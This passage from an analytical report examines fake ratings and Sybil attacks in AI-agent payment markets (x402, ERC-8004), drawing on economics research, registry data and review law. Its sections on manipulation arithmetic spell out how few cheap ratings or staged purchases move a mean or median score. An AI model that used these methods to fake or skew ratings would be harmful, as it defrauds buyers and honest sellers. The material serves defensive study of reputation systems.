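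Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes, no other stable convention does noticeably better than imposing dues on newcomers. A designer can choose what form the dues take, such as lower prices, delayed payment or small first orders, but can't abolish them while new names are free. This is a problem for x402, where most sellers are only weeks old and would owe dues at the same time.

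An entry fee replaces the dues with a payment, which wastes nothing in itself. But the fee has to deter the richest cheat. Suppose wealthy players feel the loss of a dollar one hundredth as much as poor ones do. With *a* at 0.1, the fee must be about 111 to cancel a wealthy player's gain of 1, while a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 during its whole stay. A fee high enough to stop a well-funded fraudster therefore shuts out a student with a small data service. A bond that honest players get back would burden them less, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a central authority would have to decide who forfeits it.

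They preferred to give each person one name per market for life. A player creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer with proof of the player's real identity. The issuer checks that this person has no earlier key for the market and signs the disguised one. The signature remains valid after the player removes the disguise. The issuer knows who has a name but not which name, although it could guess if the player started using the name immediately. Other players distrust anyone without such a signature, so honest newcomers no longer look like returning cheats and can trade on equal terms from the first day.

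### One owner with thousands of agents

That scheme gives each person one name, but a person may run thousands of agents. Under ERC-8004, every agent has its own identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted 32,343 agents on Ethereum up to 13 May 2026. Almost half of them were registered in batches, in 446 transactions. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, 54.9% on Base and 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. One person can hold many wallets, so ownership may be more concentrated than these figures suggest.

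If every agent's rating counts separately, an owner with enough agents can outvote everyone else. Suppose one company's thousand agents each give a seller five stars, and ten agents with different owners each give it two. The plain average is 4.97. If the platform averages each owner's ratings first, then averages across owners, the score is 2.27. The second method discards some information, because a thousand purchases reveal a seller's failure rate better than one does. But the thousand agents share an interest and probably a model, so a thousand votes would be far too many.

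Sellers need a different rule, under which each selling agent has its own quality record but penalties for fraud follow the owner to every other agent it runs. If all of an owner's agents shared one score, a careless translation agent would damage the record of a reliable data agent, and buyers couldn't tell from the score which one they were dealing with. If penalties didn't follow the owner, it could cheat through one agent, retire it and start another.

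Both rules depend on someone establishing who the owner is. A wallet address isn't enough, because a platform may register agents for many unrelated customers under one address. The legal identity that Tomašev and colleagues require would separate those customers. One person could still create Sybils by setting up several companies, but would have to pay for a company registration for each extra identity instead of a network fee.

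Proof of personhood tries to give each human exactly one credential. World ID scans a person's iris and checks the resulting code against those already enrolled. Other schemes have people meet in person at the same time, or solve puzzles in the same two-minute window so that nobody can do it for several accounts. Some of these schemes reveal nothing about the person except that they have not enrolled before.

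Such a credential shows that a distinct human enrolled at some point. That human may not control the agent now, because people can sell or rent out their credentials. If renting one cost $5, a hundred fake reviewers would cost $500. That is still much better than free wallets, but a seller of expensive services might be willing to pay it. The credential also doesn't show that the reviewer bought anything or told the truth. Ramji and colleagues note that identity credentials in general certify who someone is but don't establish the quality of the service, and that standards for human identity fit software agents poorly.

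### Screening reviews and sellers

The simplest screen is to accept reviews only from buyers. It works best if the platform keeps part of each payment. With a 15% commission, every staged sale of a $20 product costs the seller $3. On x402, a staged sale would cost only the network fee.

ERC-8004 requires even less. Its feedback files have an optional field for proof of payment. The registry stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent, but it can't detect when one of them uses a second wallet. Requiring proof of payment would at least exclude reviewers who have never paid for the service.

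A curator can instead screen the sellers. Ramji and colleagues accept that a list of vetted services resists Sybils, but doubt that human reviewers can keep up. Their x402 data contain 50,390 providers in 157 days. If each took half an hour to vet, one full-time reviewer would need more than twelve years to vet them all once. At $30 an hour, each check would cost $15. The average provider took in about $121 over those 157 days, and a typical one probably took in much less.

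Automatic checks could shorten the queue. Only 3% of the ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service endpoint, the address where other programs can reach the agent. A program could discard the rest before a person looked at them. Sellers that passed would still need repeat checks, because a seller can pass the first check and then switch to a cheaper service.

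Detecting fake reviews from their text looked more promising before language models could write them. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott et al., 2011) compared 400 real hotel reviews with 400 that people were paid to invent. The best classifier was right about 90% of the time, while three human judges scored between 53% and 62%. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey et al., 2025), people who tried to tell real product reviews from machine-written fakes were right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Language models did no better than the people.

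Even a 90% accurate detector can remove more honest reviews than fakes if fakes are uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and that the detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the honest reviews. It removes 45 fakes and 95 honest reviews, so about two thirds of the reviews it removes are honest. In a market with AI reviewers, a detector of machine-written text is even less useful, because the honest reviews are machine-written too.

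The pattern of who reviews what is harder to disguise than the text of a review. *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) draws on rare direct observations of which Amazon sellers were buying fake reviews. Those sellers used the same pool of paid reviewers, so shared reviewers linked their products into tight clusters. The method used these clusters to identify the buyers accurately, even when it had no known examples to learn from.

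That success depended on a shortage of willing reviewers, which forced unrelated sellers to share them. A seller with free wallets can create new reviewers for each listing. It still has to hide that the money comes from a common source, but Ling and colleagues found that honest agents on x402 often share a funder too. Network detection therefore probably works better where an identity costs something, since attackers then have a reason to reuse identities.

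### Testing the service itself

A tester can examine the service directly instead of relying on reviews. ERC-8004 reserves a third register, the Validation Registry, where a validator records whether an agent's work passed a check. The validator might repeat the work, with its own money at stake if it reports falsely, or it might use a cryptographic proof or secure hardware to show that a particular program ran. Such a proof or hardware can expose a seller who charges for an expensive model and runs a cheaper one, but the expensive model can still give a wrong answer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no main-network deployment of the Validation Registry up to 13 May 2026, more than three months after the standard's launch.

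Evaluators who control the payment are closer to practical use. On the agent platform Virtuals, the buyer and seller first sign an agreement, and the platform holds the money and the finished work in escrow. An evaluator agent compares the work with the agreement and decides whether the seller is paid or the buyer gets a refund. ERC-8183, a draft standard of March 2026, generalises this into a "job" with a client, a provider and an evaluator. Mao and colleagues observe that the evaluator makes it possible to trade work that has no single right answer, but also gives attackers a new target. A seller who delivers worthless work for a $50 fee can afford to offer the evaluator almost $50 to approve it.

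Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Ramji and colleagues cite a $1.00 minimum for this kind of evaluation, a hundred times the typical x402 payment. Checking every purchase would clearly be too expensive, but checking a random few may be affordable. Suppose each check costs $1 and always detects cheating, and a seller gains one cent per false sale. Suppose also that the seller posts a single bond and loses it at the first failed check.

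| Share of purchases checked | Average cost per purchase | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1.00 | more than 1 cent |
| 1 in 100 | 1 cent | more than $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 cent | more than $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 cent | more than $100 |

Checking one purchase in a thousand would add 10% to the price, and many small sellers could afford a $10 bond, so testing can work for tiny payments, at least in theory. The bond has to be larger if results take time. A seller that makes 50,000 false sales before the first result arrives has gained $500, so losing $10 would not deter it.

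Testing also works only if sellers can't recognise a test. On a public blockchain, a seller can trace a tester's wallet back to its funder, just as investigators trace Sybils, and do good work only for the tester. To prevent this, testers would need new wallets funded from varied sources, which would make them look like fraudsters.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) addresses a different weakness in ratings, which lump together checks of very unequal quality. In the proposed system, each finished task produces a record of the agent, the task, the result, the method of checking and the strength of that method. Automated tests rank as stronger than a scan of the code, and an adversarial review by an expert ranks as stronger than either. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, and a policy engine uses the cards to decide which agent gets a job, how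 much collateral it must post and how closely to check the result.

In an example from AgentReputation, a client needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which were checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, but has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, checked by expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the debugging record and ranks the second agent higher. The first agent would have to post extra collateral or start with smaller audits.

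The separation is sensible, but it leaves less evidence on each card. With 30 audits at 85%, the second agent's true success rate could plausibly lie between about 68% and 94%. On x402, splitting a seller's short record by task type would often leave nothing. To combine automated tests with expert reviews, the system also needs a number for how many tests equal one review, which a ranking of methods doesn't provide. Chishti and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with collusion between agents and verifiers, agents that learn to pass familiar tests, and the treatment of newcomers. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and generating new test tasks, but have not built or tested the system.

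### The power of whoever decides

A third party that can admit, rank and expel sellers has the power to favour some of them. It may sell services of its own, charge for a place on the list or remove a critic. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of capture and propose balancing central and decentralised oversight. But they also want to hide monitoring details from participants to prevent gaming, so an expelled seller can't tell whether the third party applied the rules fairly. By contrast, anyone can recompute a payment-based rating such as Anduin's from public data.

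Automatic punishment makes such errors more serious. If an operator freezes an honest seller's stake because of a mistaken collusion alert, the seller may go out of business before anyone reviews the case. The operator could instead limit the size of new orders until a person has looked at the evidence, and let the seller appeal to someone outside the company. Having several competing testers would also help, if sellers can't pick the most lenient one.

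Identity checks also exclude people who lack documents, live far from an iris scanner or have good reasons to remain anonymous. Friedman and Resnick's lifetime names protect privacy better than a public register of owners, but applicants still have to prove their identity to the issuer. A market could admit unidentified sellers but cap the value of their orders. The cap would be a form of dues in Friedman and Resnick's sense, and sellers who can identify themselves would be exempt.

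### What the law requires

Governments are the third party with the most power to punish, and they already regulate fake reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, issued the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024. It forbids businesses to create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. Businesses also may not buy reviews that they should have known were false, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule has no special requirements for AI, but the law firm Mintz (2024) notes that it covers AI-generated reviews.

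According to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*, the final rule doesn't expressly forbid hijacked reviews, which a seller takes from one product and attaches to another. This gap matters for agents because an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so a fraudster could buy a well-rated agent and put a worse service behind the same name. The general American ban on deceptive practices might still apply.

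Enforcement has been light. The agency's first public action under the rule was to send letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In its template, *Warning Letter* (2025), the FTC threatens penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Larger cases followed, but reviews were one complaint among several, so the outcomes do not show what fake reviews alone would cost a company. In October 2026 a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation after the agency accused it of deceptive reviews and false promises to sextortion victims, Newsroom America reported. The next month the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included suppressing negative reviews.

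The agency has also reversed itself in one case about AI. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could turn little more than a product name into a detailed review. The complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum*, charged that those details had "no relation to the user's input". In December 2025 the agency cancelled its settlement with the company, a step that DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. The agency now seems more likely to pursue businesses that post fake reviews than those that sell the writing tools.

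American law requires little of sites that host reviews. FTC staff say in guidance on the rule that a site has no obligation to investigate whether its reviews are fake. British and European law require more. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, requires those who publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In 2025 it also obtained commitments on fake reviews from Google and Amazon, in investigations it had begun under older law.

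A European Union directive that has applied since May 2022 bans false reviews and forbids traders to say that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. Shortly before it took effect, national authorities examined 223 websites and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure their reviews were authentic.

None of these laws was written with AI reviewers in mind, but an honest review by a real buyer's agent appears to be legal in the United States. FTC staff say ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for the content of their reviews, and the bans on false content apply only to businesses. An agent that reports an empty field or a slow response is also describing something that happened. But if the agent called a pair of shoes comfortable before anyone had worn them, a seller who paid for such reviews could be liable, though the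 shopper still would not be.

The rule also allows payment for honest reports. Businesses may reward reviews as long as they don't require a particular opinion, and peer prediction doesn't require one. Failing to disclose the reward could still break the broader law on deception.

The rule is less clear when the buyer is a company, as it may often be on x402. It covers reviews by consumers but doesn't define "consumer". Staff guidance says the rule's terms for testimonials exclude endorsements by businesses, so a false review from a company's purchasing agent may fall outside the rule.

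British law treats a review as fake if it claims to be based on a person's genuine experience and is not. That could include a rating from an agent that bought and checked a dataset, since its owner may never have seen the data. The owner could argue that the agent is only a measuring tool, like a program that tests the speed of an internet connection. A platform can reduce the legal doubt by labelling the review as an agent's report on a verified purchase and publishing what the agent measured.

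## What a false rating costs and what it earns

Stakes, screening and legal penalties burden honest sellers. A market could do without them if faking a rating cost more than it earned. Economists have measured the cost and the gain in markets where people write the reviews. For AI agents, the cost is easy to observe on public blockchains, but nobody has measured the gain.

### Hotels and restaurants

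*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on two websites, because researchers can rarely tell for certain which reviews are fake. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a night's stay and leaving a credit-card record. If hotels with more to gain from fake reviews have better reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and other hotels don't show the same gap, fakes are the likely reason.

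The sample covered 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities in 2011. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, including 37 with five stars. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews there than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to an independent with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These figures compare types of hotel, so they leave out any fakes that all types bought equally. They also rest on the assumption that users of the two sites like independent hotels equally.

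Freelancers were offering to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5. Mayzlin and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure was a bigger deterrent than the fee. This risk is greater for larger owners, because a fake review helps only one hotel but a penalty can hit all of the owner's hotels. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews of others in the same group. Such group-wide penalties deter fake reviews only if the site's operators know which hotels share an owner.

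Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp. Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% of the reviews as suspicious, and they used these as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to. Restaurants that faced more competition received more fake negative reviews. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, but businesses caught in a Yelp sting operation showed much the same pattern. If the pattern holds for agents, the temptation to cheat should be strong on x402, where most sellers have hardly any record.

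### The trade in Amazon reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) draws on direct observation of the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. In 2020, about 23 such groups were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each. Research assistants joined some of them and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews.

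A recruit buys the product at full price, posts a five-star review and then gets a refund through PayPal. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review as a verified purchase. About 15% of the products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24.

The seller recovers most of the refund, because Amazon passes on what the recruit paid. It loses the cost of making the product, plus tax and fees. Let *P* be the price and *g* the seller's gross margin as a share of the price. Let *t* be the sales tax rate, *f* PayPal's fee and *a* Amazon's commission. Without a cash commission, a fake review costs the seller

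*P* × (1 − *g* + *t* + *f* + *a*),

and each genuine sale it brings in earns *P* × (*g* − *a*). The review therefore pays for itself once it brings in this many extra sales:

(1 − *g* + *t* + *f* + *a*) / (*g* − *a*).

In their break-even formula, He and colleagues put the tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8% in many categories. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs about $19.40 and an extra sale earns $8, so the seller breaks even after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for products that are cheap to make, which are often the worse ones. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment.

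The same reasoning suggests that fake attacks on rivals should be rare on Amazon. The attacker would have to pay the rival's full price, and many competitors would share any sales the rival lost.

In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, but some of those sales were the recruits' own purchases, and many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time. A mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 allowed a cleaner comparison. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting just before or during the deletion, so they got little benefit from the money they spent. Compared with similar products whose sellers recruited at other times, these products' sales-rank numbers ended up about 45% higher, which means they sold less. Recruits bought products in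 both groups, so their purchases shouldn't explain the difference.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews of the products that bought fakes. But the median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted only six days. Sales fell after the campaigns ended, so the fakes didn't create lasting demand, but the products kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months.

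### What buyers lose

The Amazon data suggest that fake reviews hurt buyers. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose considerably. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting started, it exceeded 20% two months after recruiting ended. Some buyers may have given one star to correct an inflated average, but this also suggests that they felt misled. Some economic models, including one by Dellarocas, suggest that fake reviews could instead help buyers, by working like advertising, if mainly good sellers buy them to get noticed.

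*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used an experiment to estimate how much fake reviews cost shoppers. A representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom browsed an imitation of Amazon and chose one of five products, one better than the rest and one worse. Fake reviews made people more likely to choose lower-quality products, which cost them about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Teaching participants about fake reviews cut this loss by 44%, to about 7 cents. Frequent online shoppers were affected more than others, so experience alone doesn't seem to protect people.

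Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated a much smaller loss of about 24 cents, or 1% of the median purchase price. They fitted a model of the Amazon market to data on products whose sellers bought fake reviews and on those products' close competitors. Unlike the experiment, the model includes the effects of shoppers trusting all ratings less because they know some reviews are fake, and of sellers changing their prices. The median seller who bought fake reviews charged 23 cents more than it would have without fake reviews, and the median honest seller charged 6 cents less. These effects probably account for part of the gap between the two estimates. Shoppers surveyed for the same paper had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were bad at telling which products had them.

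The effect of fake reviews on the platform is less clear. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated them. In the 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though its incentive to police them remains limited. An open registry may have no operator with the incentive or the power to delete anything.

### The ERC-8004 feedback registry

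A rating in ERC-8004's open feedback registry consists of a number, two free-text tags that describe what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with evidence. Reviewers can revoke a rating, which marks it without erasing it, and anyone can post a reply. The registry returns the plain average for the reviewers and tags a reader chooses, rather than keeping an overall score.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected all 155,300 ratings made on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Ramji and colleagues cite fewer than 4,000 ratings, which would be consistent with counting only those on Ethereum.

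| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median fee to post a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
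| Rated agents left with no ratings if those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers set four conditions for a trustworthy score:

- The ratings in it measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move it far.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Manipulating it costs more than the manipulation can earn.

They conclude that the registry's plain average meets none of them.

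It fails the first because the numbers in the registry measure different things. Some are ratings out of 100, while others are response times, yes-or-no checks or revenues in dollars. On Base, 764 numbers exceed 100, and 730 of those record revenue. An agent with four ratings of 90 and one passed check, recorded as a 1, has an average of 72. Selecting a single tag helps, but people use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" mix a five-point scale with a 100-point scale, so a 4 could be very good or very bad. The researchers propose a fairly simple addition, a public list that gives each tag a unit and a permitted range. The contract would reject any number outside that range.

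Evidence of real dealings is harder to obtain. Almost no ratings came with a payment proof or a link to a task, and the registry doesn't verify the few proofs and links that were supplied. The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had paid anyone with the type of payment that x402 uses, and only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have tried a free service or paid in another currency, so the lack of a payment doesn't show that their ratings are false. But a reader can't tell those reviewers from people who never used the agent.

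### How many ratings it takes to move a score

The other two conditions depend on arithmetic. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to raise the average to *T*. One more rating, *x*, makes the average (*n* × *m* + *x*) / (*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *T* gives

*x* = (*n* + 1) × *T* − *n* × *m*.

To raise an agent's average from 70 to 90 when it has 20 ratings, the added rating *x* must be 21 × 90 − 20 × 70 = 490. The registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating is enough to move any realistic record to a target average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

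Readers can prevent this by capping each rating at a maximum, *M*. The attacker then posts *k* ratings at the maximum, which makes the average (*n* × *m* + *k* × *M*) / (*n* + *k*). This reaches the target when

*k* = *n* × (*T* − *m*) / (*M* − *T*),

rounded up. With a cap of 100, the same attack takes 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 ratings, which cost about 11 cents on Base. One wallet can post all of them. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

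Few agents have as many as 20 ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Depending on the blockchain, 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median cost of raising an agent's average to 90 was therefore a single fee, from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

Lowering a score can be even cheaper. If the lowest permitted rating is zero, lowering the average from *m* to *T* takes *n* × (*m* − *T*) / *T* ratings of zero. Eight would lower the example agent's score from 70 to 50, for about 2 cents on Base. On Amazon, attacking a rival costs more than praising one's own product because the attacker has to buy the rival's product. The registry requires no purchase, so it lacks this protection.

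### Mean or median

The researchers recommend replacing the mean with the median or with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings. A single extreme rating then has little effect. An attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control the median completely.

That protection is weak when the record is short, because an attacker needs only a few ratings to make up half of it. If all 20 honest ratings in the example are below 90, an attacker can raise the median to 100 by adding 21 perfect ones. This takes about half as many ratings as moving the capped mean. The median is even easier to move when honest ratings are divided. Suppose 12 of them are 50 and eight are 100. The mean is still 70, but five more perfect ratings raise the median from 50 to 100.

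| Scoring rule | False ratings needed to reach 90 | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, any number allowed | 1 | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| Mean, capped at 100 | 40 | $0.11 | $2.20 |
| Median, all honest ratings below 90 | 21 | $0.06 | $1.16 |
| Median, honest ratings divided | 5 | $0.01 | $0.28 |

The median resists small changes better. Raising the capped mean from 70 to 75 takes only four perfect ratings, while raising the median by the same amount can take 21 if the honest ratings are all close to 70. But an attacker never needs more than *n* + 1 perfect ratings to control the median, whereas the capped mean takes more than *n* whenever the target is closer to the cap than to the current mean. The median is therefore a good defence against one extreme rating, but switching to it can reduce the number of fake ratings needed to reach a high score.

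Limiting each wallet to one rating would force the attacker to fund 40 wallets for the attack on the capped mean, which a program can do quickly. Requiring a purchase would raise the cost more, because the attacker would pay a network fee for each staged sale. That fee averaged 1.7 cents in Ramji and colleagues' x402 data, and at that rate 40 staged purchases and ratings on Base would cost about 79 cents.

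### What a higher score might earn

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measures the gain from a false rating by the x402 payments that an agent had received. Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could attribute to them, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating, and the mean was $16.74.

This ratio compares the fee with an agent's whole revenue, while a false rating earns only the revenue from the extra sales it brings in. Nobody has measured how much a higher ERC-8004 score increases sales, but the increase needed to cover the fee is small. If serving a customer costs almost nothing, an agent with 70 cents of revenue needs a 0.4% increase to recover the 0.27 cents that a rating costs.

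More expensive attacks would have to raise revenue by much more to break even. An agent with the median revenue would have to raise it by 15% to recover the 11 cents that 40 ratings cost, and more than double it to recover the 79 cents that 40 staged purchases cost. But 79 cents is less than 5% of the mean revenue. Even a small cost per rating could therefore deter the typical seller in today's market, but not the few that earn most of the money. The comparison leaves out a seller that wants a high score to commit a single large fraud, where the gain has little to do with past revenue.

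The break-even formula for Amazon implies that software sellers can recover the cost of a fake review more easily than sellers of physical goods, who give away a product with each one. Another copy of a data file costs nothing, and a staged purchase and rating on Base cost about 2 cents in fees. A seller of one-cent requests therefore needs two extra sales to recover the cost of each fake review, while one extra sale of a $1 report pays for about fifty.

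### Who wrote the ratings

To find Sybils, the researchers traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet back to its source and flagged reviewers who shared one. Some of these groups look like plain manipulation. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder posted 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

The most obvious case came from a separate check, because the main rule excludes wallets whose first funds came from a smart contract. An operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. At the median fee, the 800 ratings cost about $2.16.

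Shared funding alone doesn't prove dishonesty. Ling and colleagues found that honest agents on x402 often share a funder. People who withdraw money from the same exchange can share one too. The study describes no exemption for such cases, so its figures could include many honest reviewers.

Some results suggest the flag covers more than paid praise. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers wrote about three quarters of all ratings. Most of its scores were 70, and its most common tag was "personality", which looks more like an automated test than a promotion. Among agents there with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 9 points. On Ethereum, they raised it by 11 points, and by 16 for agents that listed a working service, which is closer to the effect a seller would pay for.

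The payment proofs on Base are also ambiguous. Reviewers flagged by the researchers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same share of those with no evidence. The researchers conclude that a self-declared proof does not indicate whether a rating is genuine. But 669 of the ratings that claimed a payment cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the escrow account of the agent platform Virtuals. Real customers of one platform could easily share a source of funds, so the flag may be wrong about some of them. Sybils could also have made real payments to each other.

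Readers can reduce the damage from such mistakes by counting each group as one reviewer instead of deleting it. The researchers recommend similarly capping each funder's influence.

An agent's scores should also agree across blockchains if they reflect its quality. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was only 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare. Scores that close together also don't help a buyer choose between agents.

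### The standard's reply

ERC-8004 was never meant to offer the raw average rating as a trust signal. The specification warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, and the registry calculates a summary only after the reader supplies a list of reviewers. Other services are expected to assess reviewers and turn the public records into scores.

This is a fair defence of the design, because a registry that accepts everything can still be useful to readers who filter it well, just as e-mail is useful despite spam. The researchers respond that the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet, that tags have no standard meaning, and that outside services still rely on the same manipulable ratings. The last objection goes too far, because a service can combine the ratings with payment records or count only reviewers it has reason to trust. Helixa, for example, already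 ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

Filtering also changes what an attacker has to pay for. If a buyer accepts ratings only from a fixed list of reviewers, ratings from forty new wallets have no effect, so the attacker has to bribe or deceive someone on the list. The formulas above don't give the cost of that, which depends on what listed reviewers would lose if caught lying, much as a hotel group risks more than a single hotel does.

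Such a list would be short, because excluding the flagged reviewers leaves about 164 on Ethereum, 31 on BNB Smart Chain and 289 on Base. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would lose all their ratings. A strict filter can make scores expensive to fake, but until more buyers leave ratings, readers will learn nothing from it about most sellers.

### Data that would settle the question

The most important missing number is how much an agent's sales rise when its score does. Amazon's mass deletion suggests one way to find out. If a widely used scoring service dropped a group of reviewers on a known date, researchers could compare the sales of agents that lost ratings with those of similar agents that didn't. They would need to know which agent each payment was for, but at present several agents may share a wallet, and payments into escrow don't identify the seller. A marketplace could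 run a better test by showing randomly chosen buyers slightly different scores for services whose quality it had already checked.

Researchers also need to measure the full cost of a successful attack. They could set up a dummy service and pay testers to raise its score under each scoring rule. The total should include spending on wallets, staged purchases, bribes and ratings that filters remove. The posting fees in the ERC-8004 study are only a lower limit on this cost.

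A false rating keeps earning money until someone removes it, so how long it survives also matters. On Amazon, 53 days was more than enough for a campaign to pay off. An automatic filter might remove false ratings within hours, but it would have to be accurate, because honest newcomers would lose real ratings to its mistakes when they need them most.

These results should all be broken down by order size, because attackers will choose the most profitable targets. An agent that has earned 70 cents in total has little reason to spend 79 cents on forty staged purchases. For a seller that makes $40 on each order, the same attack breaks even if one attempt in fifty wins an extra order. Open ratings may therefore be safe enough for one-cent requests but too cheap to fake for anything larger.

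## Are AI reviewers honest and independent?

If fake ratings became expensive, most of the remaining ratings would come from agents that had really bought something. Those ratings help only if the agents report honestly and don't all make the same mistakes, whether a platform averages the ratings or pays for them through peer prediction. Almost all the evidence on both points comes from tests in which language models judge answers, product data or scientific papers, rather than from agents rating their own purchases.

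### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On a second leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

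Part of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract independent reviewers too, but the overlap affects a vote the same way whatever its cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, yet their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

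*SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges for a task closer to shopping, checking labels for e-commerce products. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 when two judges came from the same model family and 0.34 when they came from different families.

### The effective number of reviewers

The earlier formula for how many independent reviewers a group with shared errors is worth follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each rating misses the true quality by an error with variance *v*, and any two errors correlate at *r*. The average of *n* ratings then has an error variance of

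*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *k* independent ratings has an error variance of *v* / *k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

so *k* is the effective number of reviewers. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1 / *r* and never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

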